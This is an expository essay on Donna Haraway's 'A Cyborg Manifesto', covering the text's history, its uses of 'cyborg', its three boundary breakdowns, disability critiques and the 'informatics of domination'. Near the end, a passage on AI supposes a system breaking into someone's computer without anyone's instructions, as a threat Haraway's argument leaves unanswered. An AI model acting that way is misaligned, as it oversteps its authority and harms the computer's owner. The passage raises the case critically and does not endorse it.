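# Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto": organism, machine and identity

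## What the essay is and what it means by a cyborg

"A Cyborg Manifesto" is an essay by Donna Haraway, an American scholar who trained as a biologist before moving into the history of science and feminist theory. It first appeared in 1985 in *Socialist Review*, a journal of the American left. Haraway uses the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as an image of how people live at the end of the twentieth century. She argues that the lines between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical no longer hold, and that feminists can act together without believing that all women share a nature. Turnbull (2025), in *The Salience of the "Cyborg Manifesto"*, counts translations of the essay into at least a dozen languages. The essay is difficult, full of jokes and topical references, and the meaning of "cyborg" changes from page to page.

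### The commission

In Logic's interview *A Giant Bumptious Litter* (2019), Haraway recalled that Jeff Escoffier, an editor at *Socialist Review*, asked five people to write no more than five pages each on Marxist feminism and its future. Ronald Reagan had just won the presidency, and they expected "a hard right turn". Escoffier also asked her to represent the journal at a conference of the New and Old Lefts in Cavtat, in what was then Yugoslavia, and she wrote a short paper on reproductive biotechnology for it. The few women who attended joined with the women staff who were looking after everyone, put their papers aside and issued statements on feminist topics instead. Haraway then went home to Santa Cruz, where in 1980 she had taken up the first tenured post in feminist theory in the United States, and wrote a response to Escoffier that was much longer than five pages.

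Haraway was writing for socialist feminists, who explain women's subordination through class and labour as well as gender. Marx began with wage labour, and socialist feminists extended his analysis to unpaid work such as keeping house and raising children. His theory had left out this work, which most women did every day.

Many of these readers were also protesting against nuclear weapons. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles that soon became known as Star Wars. In England, women had been camping outside the air base at Greenham Common since 1981, and in California the Livermore Action Group was protesting at a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway (2016) imagines the Livermore group as "a kind of cyborg society" because it managed to hold together "witches, engineers, elders, perverts,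 Christians, mothers, and Leninists".

The other half of the background is cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off; a body keeps its temperature steady in much the same way. Since the same diagram can represent both, a cyberneticist can describe an animal and a machine as the same sort of system. Haraway had been writing about this way of thinking in biology since the late 1970s, and her idea of the cyborg starts from it.

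### From 1983 to 2016

In the first note to the 1991 version of *A Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway traces the essay to a talk at Barnard College in April 1983, subtitled "political dilemmas of a cyborg feminist". She also mentions a 1984 German article, "Lieber Kyborg als Göttin", as an earlier version of "the paper on genetic engineering". Its title means "rather a cyborg than a goddess", so Haraway had the essay's last line a year before *Socialist Review* printed it. The article may have grown out of the Cavtat paper, which also dealt with biotechnology, but this is a guess.

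*Socialist Review*'s editorial collectives disagreed about the essay. The East Coast collective thought it a naive embrace of technology and argued against publishing it, but the Berkeley collective insisted, and it came out under Escoffier's editorship. The East Coast objection overlooks a good deal of the essay. Haraway calls cyborgs "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", and her first examples include the speeded-up factory and the electronic battlefield. Still, the objection had some basis. She also writes that intense pleasure in machine skill "ceases to be a sin", and the protesters outside the weapons laboratories had some reason to ask which machines she meant.

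The five pages had become forty-three in print (pages 65 to 107), according to *Donna Haraway* (Novak, 2011), a bibliography that the librarian John Novak compiled for a lecture series. The title was "A Manifesto for Cyborgs: Science, Technology, and Socialist Feminism in the 1980s". Haraway revised the essay for her 1991 book *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women*, and most people have read that version. She called it "A Cyborg Manifesto" there and changed "1980s" in the subtitle to "Late Twentieth Century", which widens its scope from a decade to an era. Novak also lists a 1989 anthology with the new title. If that date is right, the new title predates the book.

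Some passages in the 1991 text cannot have been in the 1985 original. One is a paragraph on *Dawn*, Octavia Butler's 1987 novel about a Black woman who mediates between the survivors of a nuclear war and the extraterrestrials who want to merge with them. Another is a note on a protest in May 1987 at the nuclear test site in Nevada, where Haraway and her friends, calling themselves the Surrogate Others, crawled out of the body of a large home-made desert worm. Haraway (2004) reprinted the original wording in *The Haraway Reader*, and comparing the two versions shows smaller changes. The 1985 text has monsters with "a different unconscious and a different logic of repression", but the 1991 text omits the unconscious. The phrase "cyborg colonization of work" also loses its "of", probably by accident.

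The University of Minnesota Press reprinted the essay in 2016 in *Manifestly Haraway*. That edition still omits the "of" and adds at least one new error. In a note on postmodernism, it has "most modernist critique" where the 1991 version has "postmodernist critique".

The dates of the two versions matter more than the preposition dropped from the title, because a reader who mistakes the 1991 text for the 1985 one will credit Haraway with saying during Reagan's presidency what she said after it. The two versions are commonly confused. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Haraway, Donna J* combines the later title with the earlier subtitle, Turnbull gives the full 1991 title with the year 1985, and Haraway herself writes in a note that *Socialist Review* published "The Cyborg Manifesto".

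### Four meanings of one word

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg" in 1960 as short for "cybernetic organism". They suggested altering a space traveller's body so that it regulated itself in space without conscious effort, instead of carrying an earthly environment along. Turnbull begins the cyborg's history with the laboratory rodents that stood in for astronauts, some with brain implants and some with tiny dialysis bags.

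A cyborg in this sense combines organism and machine, whereas a robot is entirely machine and an android is a robot in human shape. It is closer to the enhanced human of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and other human limits by technical means. But the enhanced human is the same self with better equipment, and Haraway rejects that self. She thinks the worst thing the cyborg could become is the "man in space", free "at last from all dependency". Her own cyborgs are "needy for connection". She uses the word loosely, though. Her emblem of cyborg culture is Rachel from the film *Blade Runner*, a manufactured person whom many viewers would call an android, and in the Logic interview she likened cyborgs to "R2-D2 or a pacemaker", although R2-D2 is a robot.

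Within the essay the word does at least four jobs.

Haraway uses "cyborg" for real couplings of organism and machine. She writes that modern medicine is full of them, "each conceived as coded devices", a phrase that reflects cybernetics. A pacemaker, for example, senses the heart's electrical rhythm and responds to it, so heart and device form a feedback loop, which a wooden leg and its wearer do not. But Haraway also calls Southeast Asian village women working in electronics factories "real-life cyborgs". They need not have any device in their bodies, because their jobs couple them to machines.

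In "A Cyborg Manifesto", a cyborg is a figure of science fiction that is "simultaneously animal and machine". Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, in which a girl's brain runs a complex machine, fits this definition exactly. Octavia Butler's *Dawn* doesn't fit, because its aliens trade genes rather than circuits. But when Haraway turns to the novels she discusses later in the essay, she counts nearly any creature that crosses a boundary as a cyborg.

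Haraway claims that everyone alive in the late twentieth century is a cyborg. The cyborg is also a political myth, an invented creature that is partial, ironic and uninterested in lost innocence. She recommends this temperament to people who want to resist domination together.

In the essay's best-known passage, Haraway says that by the late twentieth century, "a mythic time", "we are all chimeras", by which she means cyborgs: "theorized and fabricated hybrids of machine and organism". She adds, "The cyborg is our ontology; it gives us our politics." An ontology is an account of what exists, so she is claiming that people are cyborgs, not just that they might picture themselves that way. The passage makes several claims, some much stronger than others. *Fabricated* hybrids are people with pacemakers and similar devices, who are a minority. *Theorized* hybrids could include everyone, if biologists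 and engineers now describe all bodies as systems that process information. Only the second reading supports the word "all". Neither reading supports the claim that the cyborg "gives us our politics". A bomber pilot wired into a command network is as much a cyborg as anyone else, and neither having an implant nor fitting an engineer's diagram makes a person a socialist or a feminist.

Haraway's sliding between fact and fiction also has advantages. If hospitals, armies and employers describe and treat people as information systems, then people live partly as information systems, whether or not they have any metal in them. Her refusal to separate the two captures this better than a tidy definition would. It also denies her readers a place in nature, outside technology, from which to condemn it.

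Because Haraway uses "cyborg" in several senses, an objection to one can be answered by switching to another. If a critic says that most people have no implants, the reply is that the cyborg is a way of describing bodies. If the critic then says that a description commits nobody to a politics, the reply is that the cyborg is a myth. The argument is stronger when its three parts are judged separately. The first is a claim about how science and industry now treat living things, which evidence can confirm or refute. The second is an inference that, if the first claim is true, a politics that appeals to untouched nature has lost its basis. The third is a proposal that the cyborg is a good image for future politics. A reader can accept any of these without accepting the next.

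Haraway says we are all cyborgs, which leaves the people whom the word fits most literally with no special claim to it. Turnbull reports the writer Jillian Weise's complaint that the essay "coopts cyborg identity while eliminating reference to disabled people", some of whom depend on machines to stay alive. "Eliminating" is too strong, since Haraway does suggest that severely disabled people may have the most intense experience of joining with devices. But she gives them only a sentence or two and a note before moving on to McCaffrey's singing ship.

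### Irony and blasphemy

In the first paragraph, Haraway says she is building "an ironic political myth faithful to feminism, socialism, and materialism", and faithful in the way that blasphemy is. By irony she means more than saying one thing and meaning another. She means holding on to incompatible things because both are true, and accepting "contradictions that do not resolve into larger wholes, even dialectically". With "dialectically" she criticizes fellow Marxists, who expect a conflict between opposites to end in a higher unity.

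Haraway adds that blasphemy "is not apostasy". An apostate leaves the church, while a blasphemer stays and insults what it holds sacred. Haraway stays inside socialist feminism but is irreverent about ideas it treats as sacred, chiefly the innocence of nature and the natural unity of women. She says this protects her from "the moral majority within", a pun on the Moral Majority, the Christian conservative organisation that had backed Reagan. Her religious vocabulary comes from her upbringing; in the Logic interview she describes herself as a "way too pious" Catholic child.

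Turnbull reads the blasphemy as repossession, in which Haraway takes a cyborg created with military and corporate money and claims it for feminism, adding it to a line of female monsters such as Medusa and the Sphinx. This reading explains the essay's tone well. Turnbull also says that the essay is neither empirical nor logical, and that its six parts hang together like a cat's cradle. Haraway's own words suggest otherwise. She labels two of her statements as premises, and she says that her politics rests on "claims about fundamental changes in the nature of class, race, and gender". Such claims are true or false, and in the Logic interview she denied ever having held that truth is a matter of perspective, counting the manifesto among the works opposed to that view.

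It is hard to tell which statements in "A Cyborg Manifesto" are meant as claims. Sometimes the irony helps make a point. Haraway describes two views of a cyborg world. In one, a "grid of control" closes over the planet, and in the other, people live unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She asks her readers to see both at once, which they can do because the first concerns what the builders of the technology want and the second what other people might do with it. Elsewhere, she leaves readers to resolve the contradiction themselves. Early on, the new electronic machines are "so deadly", but near the end, machines "do not dominate or threaten us". The second remark could mean that people dominate people and use machines to do it, and the words just before it, about being responsible for machines, favour that reading.

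It seems safest to read as assertions the claims that Haraway backs with evidence or repeats in plain prose. On her last pages she repeats two such claims, that "universal, totalizing theory is a major mistake" and that taking responsibility for science and technology means refusing "a demonology of technology".

Readers who don't separate these senses of the word tend to take away only the first. In 1997 Hari Kunzru profiled Haraway for the technology magazine *Wired*. The profile used the cyborg as a literal comment on how far people had merged with their machines and set the feminist theory aside. Kunzru wrote that her name had a cachet "usually reserved for techno acts or new phenethylamines" (a family of drugs). The literal reading persists in *Donna J. Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs"*, a sympathetic account in which Shapiro counts most of us as cyborgs already because of glasses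 and artificial teeth. But a lens bends light in the same way whether or not anyone thinks of the eye as a coded device, and nothing political follows from wearing one.

By 2004 Haraway was complaining that too many people had read the essay as the ramblings of a "blissed-out, technobunny, fembot". She called the essay "a nearly sober socialist-feminist statement". But she had told her readers that they were cyborgs, qualified only by the word "mythic", so it was understandable that some took her literally.

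## Three boundaries: human and animal, organism and machine, physical and non-physical

Haraway bases her claim that everyone is a cyborg on three "boundary breakdowns", in each of which, in her view, a distinction no longer cleanly separates two kinds of thing. She covers all three in about three pages and asserts more than she proves, so readers have to supply much of the evidence from the science of the time.

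### Human and animal

Haraway writes that the boundary between human and animal is "thoroughly breached" in "United States scientific culture". People had distinguished humans from animals by language, tool use, social behaviour and mental events, but she thinks none of these "really convincingly settles the separation". In 1960 Jane Goodall had watched wild chimpanzees strip twigs and fish for termites with them, and psychologists had since taught apes signs from American Sign Language. Haraway herself cites Frans de Waal's 1982 book about chimpanzees in a Dutch zoo, where males formed alliances to win and keep rank. She credits evolutionary theory with reducing the line between humans and animals to "a faint trace".

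Many of Haraway's first readers had reason to defend the line between humans and animals. Sociobiologists were explaining male dominance by natural selection, and feminists often answered that culture shapes human behaviour, so findings about baboons don't apply to people. Haraway gives up this defence. She says biological determinism is "only one position" on what it means for humans to be animals, and radicals can argue for others. This is one of the most useful arguments in the essay, because the old defence depended on a gap between humans and animals that researchers kept narrowing.

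Haraway's evidence supports a weaker claim than that the boundary between human and animal is "thoroughly breached". Her claim about language was already in dispute when she wrote. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded that Nim, a chimpanzee he had raised to sign, mostly copied his teachers and did not build sentences. Even if every trait she lists turned up in some other species, humans could still differ from other animals, just as red differs from orange although no single wavelength divides them. Humans may differ from chimpanzees by a cluster of traits, or by the degree to which they have traits that both species share. Her evidence does rule out the view that only humans have minds.

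### Organism and machine

According to Haraway, machines before cybernetics "were not self-moving, self-designing, autonomous". If one seemed alive, people had to imagine a ghost inside it. This kept the old division between living spirit and dead mechanism. Philosophers who described the body as a machine made the same division by attributing everything lively to the mind. Haraway calls both ways of relating machine and organism "obsolete, unnecessary".

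Haraway thinks that newer machines have blurred, among other things, the difference between "self-developing and externally designed". She writes that "our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." An embryo develops from within, while a clockmaker decides in advance everything a clock will do. A program that adjusts itself in response to its results falls somewhere between them. Haraway gives no such example, but Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s learned to play better than Samuel did, so he had designed how it learned but not the skill it ended up with.

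In 1985 few machines learned anything, and none grew or healed. Haraway's argument therefore depends largely on a change in biology, where researchers had begun to describe organisms as carriers of code. She concludes that there is "no fundamental, ontological separation in our formal knowledge of machine and organism". But describing two things in the same code doesn't make them the same kind of thing. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a simple circuit are different kinds of thing, even though they obey the same equation and engineers use one to model the other.

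Haraway has a better argument available, which is that describing organisms and machines in the same terms can let engineers connect them. She writes that "any component can be interfaced with any other" once someone has constructed the right code. A pacemaker, for example, works because its designers treated the heartbeat as a signal. A shared description makes the boundary between organism and machine easy to cross, which matters a good deal in practice. But the boundary remains, since a surgeon replacing a pacemaker's battery can still easily tell the device from the patient.

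### Physical and non-physical

Haraway calls the distinction between physical and non-physical "a subset" of the one between organism and machine. She doesn't say why, but her mention of the ghost in the machine suggests a reason. People used to tell organisms from machines partly by crediting organisms with something immaterial, such as a soul or a mind, which a steam engine plainly lacked. If machines now seem immaterial too, that way of telling them apart no longer works.

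Haraway's evidence is miniaturization. Television sets were pieces of furniture in the 1950s, and by the 1980s manufacturers were advertising sets for the wrist. The silicon chip is "a surface for writing", etched at a scale too small to see. Chips are also everywhere, and Haraway compares them to an "upstart god" who mocks the ubiquity and spirituality of God the Father. She writes that "our best machines are made of sunshine" because they are "nothing but signals".

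Haraway's claim that the best machines are "nothing but signals" is literally false, because signals are physical and so are the factories that etch the chips. She knows this, since the same sentence ends with "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore", where people lost jobs or took bad ones as production moved. She adds that people are "nowhere near so fluid" as their machines. But people now notice less of the machinery. Her example is the cruise missile, which is small enough to travel through Europe by road. She admires the women of Greenham Common for seeing what the missile was part of when trade unionists with defence jobs to protect did not. This is the weakest of her three boundary breakdowns as a claim about what exists, but it may be the most useful as a warning that people overlook power when its equipment is small and clean.

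### From broken boundaries to politics

Haraway's "breached" could state a fact about animals and machines, report a change in how American scientists describe them, or recommend that people stop guarding the difference. Her qualifications, such as "our formal knowledge" and what "counts as nature", mostly favour the second reading. That claim could be true even if the scientists were wrong. It is also too weak for her purpose, because feminists have often rejected what scientists say about women and could reject this as well. For humans and animals she can fall back on common descent, which is a fact however people describe it. She has no comparable fact for organisms and machines. When she writes "obsolete, unnecessary", she moves from description to recommendation, since people may have dropped a distinction that they still need.

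Haraway never sets out her argument in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The distinctions between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical have failed.
2. The ranked dualisms of Western thought rest on those distinctions.
3. The dualisms have served the domination of women, people of colour, nature, workers and animals.
4. Feminists should therefore stop defending the distinctions and take responsibility for how people draw boundaries.

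A dualism is a pair of opposed categories, usually with one ranked above the other. Haraway lists fourteen. Six are familiar rankings: God over man, self over other, male over female, civilized over primitive, culture over nature and mind over body. Three separate doers from what they use or make: maker and made, agent and resource, active and passive. The other five are more abstract: whole and part, total and partial, reality and appearance, truth and illusion, right and wrong. In her account, the dominant side needs the other "to mirror the self". A master can think himself independent only while somebody else does the work, so his independence is an illusion, which the servant is better placed to see. Haraway begins the history of these dualisms with Aristotle, who called the slave a living tool and thought men naturally fitter to rule than women.

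Neither human/animal nor organism/machine is among the fourteen pairs, so the second step needs more argument. A sharp line between humans and animals supports culture/nature, and the idea of the inert machine supports maker/made and active/passive. But it is hard to see how an intelligent chimpanzee or a miniature television weakens right/wrong or truth/illusion. Haraway also needs those two pairs herself, since she thinks domination is wrong and objects to total theories because they miss "most of reality". Her best reply is a remark from elsewhere in the essay: "Some differences are playful; some are poles of world historical systems of domination." On that view, people can still distinguish truth from illusion, as long as they don't assign truth to one group and illusion to another.

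The history in the third step is sound but one-sided. Slaveholders priced people like livestock, and British abolitionists answered with a medallion of a kneeling man in chains and the motto "Am I not a man and a brother?" The abolitionists relied on the line between human and animal to demand that all humans count. Since both slaveholders and abolitionists have used the distinction, its history alone doesn't show that feminists should give it up.

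Haraway argues for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries" but also for "responsibility in their construction", although readers often take her conclusion to be a call to abolish boundaries. The definition of death is a good example, though not one she uses. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working, doctors could no longer rely on the heartbeat to tell the living from the dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed the permanent loss of brain function as a new criterion. A machine had blurred the line, and people had to redraw it, give their reasons and answer for the results. As Haraway writes: "We are responsible for boundaries; we are they." Her conclusion holds up against most of the objections to her premises, because people have to decide where to draw a line whether the old one has collapsed or only become awkward.

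### Control and kinship

Haraway considers the American left's view of machines one-sided. She names Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), which argues that technical efficiency absorbs all opposition to industrial society, and Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* (1980), which blames early modern science for replacing a living earth with a dead mechanism. She says such books treat domination by technology as necessary and call readers back to "an imagined organic body". She objects that this body is imaginary, and that people who regard technology as demonic leave it to generals and companies.

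Haraway therefore demands that people see both the control and the kinship in a cyborg world. She says each view reveals dominations and possibilities "unimaginable from the other vantage point", and that "single vision produces worse illusions than double vision". Someone who sees only kinship will miss the weapons, and someone who sees only control will miss the Silicon Valley engineers who would rather not work on them and whom Haraway hopes to recruit.

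Double vision doesn't determine which machines people should accept. The women at Greenham Common wanted the cruise missiles gone, not kinship with them, and Haraway's admiration for the women suggests that she would allow people to reject particular machines outright. On her last page she says that her dream means "both building and destroying machines", but she rules out refusing technology as such.

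The ultrasound image of a fetus is a harder case for Haraway. A scanner sends pulses of sound into the abdomen, times the echoes and computes a picture, so living tissue and software together produce the fetus on the screen. Marilyn Maness Mehaffy has argued that this makes it an almost perfect cyborg and, for the same reason, a limit to cyborg theory. Heather Latimer explains that viewers see a separate little person, independent of both the pregnant woman and the equipment, rather than a hybrid. *The Silent Scream*, a 1984 anti-abortion film built around an ultrasound recording, used the image in this way. Ultrasound thus helped to reinforce a boundary it should have blurred, to the detriment of the pregnant woman.

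Haraway anticipated part of this. She writes that medicine has opened women's bodies to "visualization" and "intervention", and she calls control over the interpretation of bodily boundaries "a major feminist issue". But she also writes, without naming any exceptions, that "high-tech culture challenges these dualisms". The example of the scan suggests that this effect depends on who shows the picture and what they say it is.

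In *Donna Haraway’s Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, July 2026), Meghan O'Gieblyn points out that feminists have responded to sexual deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, by campaigning for laws that make the boundary between real and fake as clear as possible. To O'Gieblyn, this seems to run against Haraway's enthusiasm for digital technology. The campaign certainly conflicts with the half of Haraway's formula that takes pleasure in confusing boundaries, but it fits the other half well, since the campaigners are taking responsibility for a boundary.

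### Who gets to be a cyborg

People who depend on devices are the clearest test of the claim about organisms and machines. Haraway suggests that "severely handicapped people", such as paraplegics, may feel more strongly than anyone else what she calls "complex hybridization" with devices. The disability scholar Alison Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, objects that disabled people appear here only as illustrations. Haraway doesn't ask what living with a device is like, what it costs or whether it hurts. Her one example is the fictional girl in *The Ship Who Sang*, an odd choice for a feminist because the disabled child survives only by losing her body. Haraway no longer mentions disabled people when she turns to political alliances.

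Kafer also examines the phrase "severely handicapped". Haraway knew other terms, since she writes "disabled/differently abled" in a note to the same sentence. Kafer suspects that she chose "severely handicapped" because she needed readers to picture total dependence on machines. This is a guess about motive, and "handicapped" was the ordinary word in American law in the 1970s. Still, Haraway kept the phrase in the 1991 revision, a year after the Americans with Disabilities Act. The complaint about missing analysis holds whatever Haraway's motive was.

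Kafer adds that a brace that helps someone walk may also break down the skin. One bionic hand that the press celebrated cost eighteen thousand dollars, when almost a third of disabled Americans lived below the poverty line. Kafer also finds that the word "cyborg" can restore the division it was supposed to upset. When the runner Oscar Pistorius, who had two prosthetic legs, tried to qualify for the 2008 Olympics, journalists wrote about cyborgs competing against non-cyborgs, as if the other runners were purely natural. They did not use the word for athletes accused of doping. As with the fetal scan, seeing body and machine combined gave people a firmer idea of a purely natural body.

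Kafer wants to keep the cyborg and argue over it, while the American poet Jillian Weise wants to reclaim it. In *The Dawn of the 'Tryborg'* (The New York Times, 2016), Weise describes wearing a leg with a computerized knee that runs for 40 to 45 hours on a charge. She can't feel where she ends and the computer begins until the leg beeps, goes into "dead mode" and leaves her walking "like a penguin". Her experience bears on Haraway's claim about the boundary between organism and machine, since she stops noticing that boundary while the leg works and notices it again when the battery runs out. Weise calls nondisabled people who pose as cyborgs "tryborgs" and counts Haraway among them: "she's not disabled; she has no interface; she uses the term as a metaphor."

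Weise contrasts the tryborg with the "common cyborg", who, she told T. K. Dalton in *Making Space for the Common Cyborg*, is "already alive and plugging herself into a wall somewhere". She explained that a low battery in her leg differs from one in a phone because it determines whether she can walk. Her Granta essay "Common Cyborg" opens with her putting off removing the leg at night because she is a woman who lives alone. The leg has a man's calf because the company makes no other kind, and she must stay under 110 pounds to use it. Haraway's sentence about hybridization leaves out these details, which are political as well as personal.

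Weise's own boundary is less firm than it sounds. In *As a cyborg I seek a disabled reality*, Weise states that "to be a cyborg, one has to be disabled", and in the newspaper article she says that cyborgs depend on a computer for some major bodily function. The disability scholar Earle, who adopts the idea of the common cyborg, extends it to people who rely on wheelchairs, Ritalin or beta blockers. Many people who take beta blockers don't think of themselves as disabled, and a wheelchair need not contain a computer, so this boundary, too, is one that people draw for a purpose. Haraway could make the same point, but she would have to add that she drew the previous boundary without consulting the people it most concerned. Kafer reports an interview in which Haraway made a similar concession about another group, admitting that her essay "partly ends up further imperializing" the Malaysian factory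 worker. She also said that she would now be more careful about calling other people cyborgs.

### Companion species and AI

Weise jokes that tryborgs who tire of speaking for cyborgs take a detour into animal studies, where their subjects can't answer back. Haraway had turned to animals by 2003, when she published *The Companion Species Manifesto* and placed cyborgs within a larger family of creatures that live with and shape one another. Dogs were her main example. In a line that Kafer quotes, Haraway writes that cyborgs "no longer do the work of a proper herding dog" in gathering up the threads of an inquiry. The change repairs a weakness in the original argument, because Haraway can describe how humans and dogs made each other without claiming that the difference between them has broken down. Humans bred dogs, and dogs changed how humans hunted and herded, but a shepherd and a collie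 remain two different animals. Kafer is less enthusiastic about the dogs. She notices that the agility contests Haraway writes about require able-bodied dogs, and she looks back "longingly at the cyborg". Haraway has since moved further from machines. Pérez-Lanzac (2026), in *Donna Haraway, philosopher*, reports that at 81 she thinks by putting herself in the position of decomposing matter.

Other writers have applied the 1985 argument to artificial intelligence. In *Disclosure and Dissolution*, Matthews (2026), an artist who collaborates with AI, invokes Haraway against calls to pause its development, because "the point is not to draw boundaries between human and machine". But Haraway asks people to take responsibility for drawing boundaries, and she praises women who tried to stop a deployment. Matthews's practical objection, that nobody can coordinate a pause while military programmes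 stay out of negotiations, does not draw on Haraway. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) cite her to support the view that moral consideration arises from relationships and needs no proof of inner states, and they count servers and chat interfaces as an AI's body. Haraway's cyborg is part organism, however, and a language model alone has no organism in it. A model and its daily user might together make a cyborg, but that would not settle the model's own moral standing. Neither paper addresses Haraway's assurance that machines "do not dominate or threaten us". She reasons that the machine is "an aspect of our embodiment", which fits an artificial leg, but she offers no argument about systems that act on their own. If an AI system broke into somebody's computer without instructions from anyone, Haraway could still hold the people who built and ran the system responsible,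 but their responsibility would not reduce the threat to the computer's owner.

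## The informatics of domination

Haraway thinks that once scientists describe living things and machines in the same terms, employers and governments can manage both by the same methods. She calls the resulting world order the "informatics of domination", informatics being the study of information processing, and compares its scale to that of industrial capitalism. She charts the change in thirty-two pairs of terms, each matching one from the "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" with one from the "scary new networks" that she thinks are replacing them.

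### The chart

Six of the pairs give a fair idea of the whole:

| Old order | New order |
|---|---|
| Organism | Biotic component |
| Reproduction | Replication |
| Family wage | Comparable worth |
| Labour | Robotics |
| Mind | Artificial intelligence |
| White capitalist patriarchy | Informatics of domination |

An organism is a whole whose parts keep it alive. A biotic component is a living part of a larger system, and engineers judge it by its inputs and outputs. In 1978 researchers in California got bacteria to make human insulin, and drug companies have used such bacteria as production equipment ever since. Reproduction makes a new individual, usually from two parents, whereas replication copies a sequence. Haraway says biologists now treat sex as one reproductive strategy among many, with advantages and disadvantages. One disadvantage is that males bear no young, so an all-female population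 that clones itself can grow twice as fast, other things being equal.

Marx thought that labour made people human, whereas a robotics engineer breaks it into motions that any suitable device can perform. Haraway sees a similar change in ideas about the mind, where the "integrity" of the self gives way to "decision procedures and expert systems". Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics.

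The chart's last pair, white capitalist patriarchy and the informatics of domination, sums up the rest. Under the first, people claim power over others because of what those others supposedly are, while under the second, administrators sort people by measurements. Haraway doesn't think this change ends racism, because the old ranking survives when experts stop calling a people primitive and start discussing its rate of modernization.

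The right-hand column isn't all bad, though. Under the family wage, an employer paid a man enough to support a wife and children. Its counterpart on the right, comparable worth, was a feminist demand that employers score jobs for skill, effort and responsibility and pay the same for jobs with equal scores. It belongs there because it converts unlike jobs into points on one scale, but many women stood to gain from it.

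Haraway gives no dates for the pairs, and they vary widely in kind: Freud gives way to Lacan, and the Second World War to Star Wars. The chart works better as a set of prompts than as a theory of history. In *Informatics of Domination* (Blas, Jue and Rhee, 2025), each contributor takes a pair as a prompt, and several add a third term, such as "Generation" after "Representation" and "Simulation".

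Haraway says that nobody can call the items in the right-hand column natural, and that this "subverts naturalistic coding for the left-hand side as well". She doesn't explain why, but the history of biology suggests a reason. In the 1820s the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards borrowed the division of labour from economists to explain how organs share the work of a body. The concept of the organism was already partly modelled on the workshop, so people who defended social hierarchy by comparing society to an organism were drawing on ideas that had come from economics.

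This is a good argument against appeals to "organic" sex roles. It doesn't show that the two columns are equally artificial, since a reader could dismiss "biotic component" as an engineering fiction and keep "organism" as the more accurate word. People can also still defend male dominance in the new vocabulary. Haraway mentions sociobiologists who used a "genetic calculus" to explain it as inevitable.

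### From code to control

Behind the chart is an argument about code, which Haraway spreads over several pages. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Communications engineers and biologists both describe what they study as code, whether it is a signal on a telephone line or a gene in a cell.
2. Information gives them a common unit.
3. People can take apart, recombine and exchange whatever they measure in that unit.
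4. Control therefore works on flows and on interfaces, the points where systems meet, and no longer on whole objects.
5. Anything that interrupts the flow appears as "stress", a breakdown in communication.

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in an event of probability *p* as −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a position in a DNA sequence, with four equally likely bases, carries two. The measure applies to so many things because it ignores what a message means. Haraway's model of the informatics of domination is C3I, the military's abbreviation for command, control, communication and intelligence, which she lists as an $84 billion item in the 1984 American defence budget.

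She predicts that attempts to control childbearing will use the language of "rates, costs of constraints, degrees of freedom". Demographers were already using something close to it. Officials turn each birth into a record, with a date and the mother's age. From the records they compute a total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children an average woman would bear, which planners can compare with forecasts for grain or school places. In 1978 the demographer John Bongaarts took this rate apart:

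TFR = C<sub>m</sub> × C<sub>c</sub> × C<sub>a</sub> × C<sub>i</sub> × TF

TF is the number of children a woman could biologically have, about 15 on average. The other factors, each between 0 and 1, represent the effects of marriage patterns, contraception, abortion and the infertile months after a birth. With values of 0.7, 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the average woman has 4.2 children. If wider use of contraception lowers its factor to 0.25, she has 2.1. A planner can therefore choose which factor to change without having any view of what a family should be.

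Governments act on these factors at interfaces such as the clinic, the supply of pills and the payment for an operation. During India's Emergency of 1975–77, officials gave teachers and other public employees quotas of people to bring in for sterilization, and surgeons operated on millions. A villager who hid from them counted as a shortfall against the quota. Haraway uses "stress" to mean this treatment of a refusal as a fault in the system to be corrected.

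The birth-rate example fits Haraway's steps well, except that it doesn't involve Shannon's unit, because a birth rate is just a number. Her third step is the weakest. Two computer files can contain the same number of bits and still be useless as replacements for each other. Bacteria can make human insulin because bacterial and human cells read genes in nearly the same way, and this similarity comes from common descent, not from a unit of measurement.

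The immune system shows the same difficulty. Haraway says that immunologists study "coding and recognition systems" and treat disease as a failure to tell self from other. She also mentions babies with baboon hearts, an allusion to Baby Fae, a newborn who was given one by the surgeon Leonard Bailey in 1984. She lived about three weeks, and Bailey later blamed mismatched blood groups. It was accurate enough to describe the problem as one of recognition, but Bailey still could not change how her body responded to the heart.

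### The homework economy

Haraway admits that this argument is "at a rarefied level" and turns to work. The economist Richard Gordon coined "homework economy" for jobs that come to resemble those once given to women. Some of this work is done at home, such as assembling electronics at the kitchen table, but most of it is done elsewhere. Men's jobs can be "feminized" too, by which Haraway means that workers become extremely vulnerable, that employers see them "less as workers than as servers", and that their hours "make a mockery of a limited work day". She adds that such workers can be "disassembled, reassembled", terms she had just used for code. She doesn't reduce the change to deskilling, because some of the new jobs need a high level of skill.

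Haraway connects these jobs to the family. As unions lost the jobs that had paid a family wage and governments cut welfare, more women had to earn a living while caring for children and old people, often without a second income. Black women in the United States had long lived like this. Many had left domestic service for clerical work and were still poor. Since white men now faced permanent job loss as well, Haraway expects alliances across race and sex to become "necessary, not just nice".

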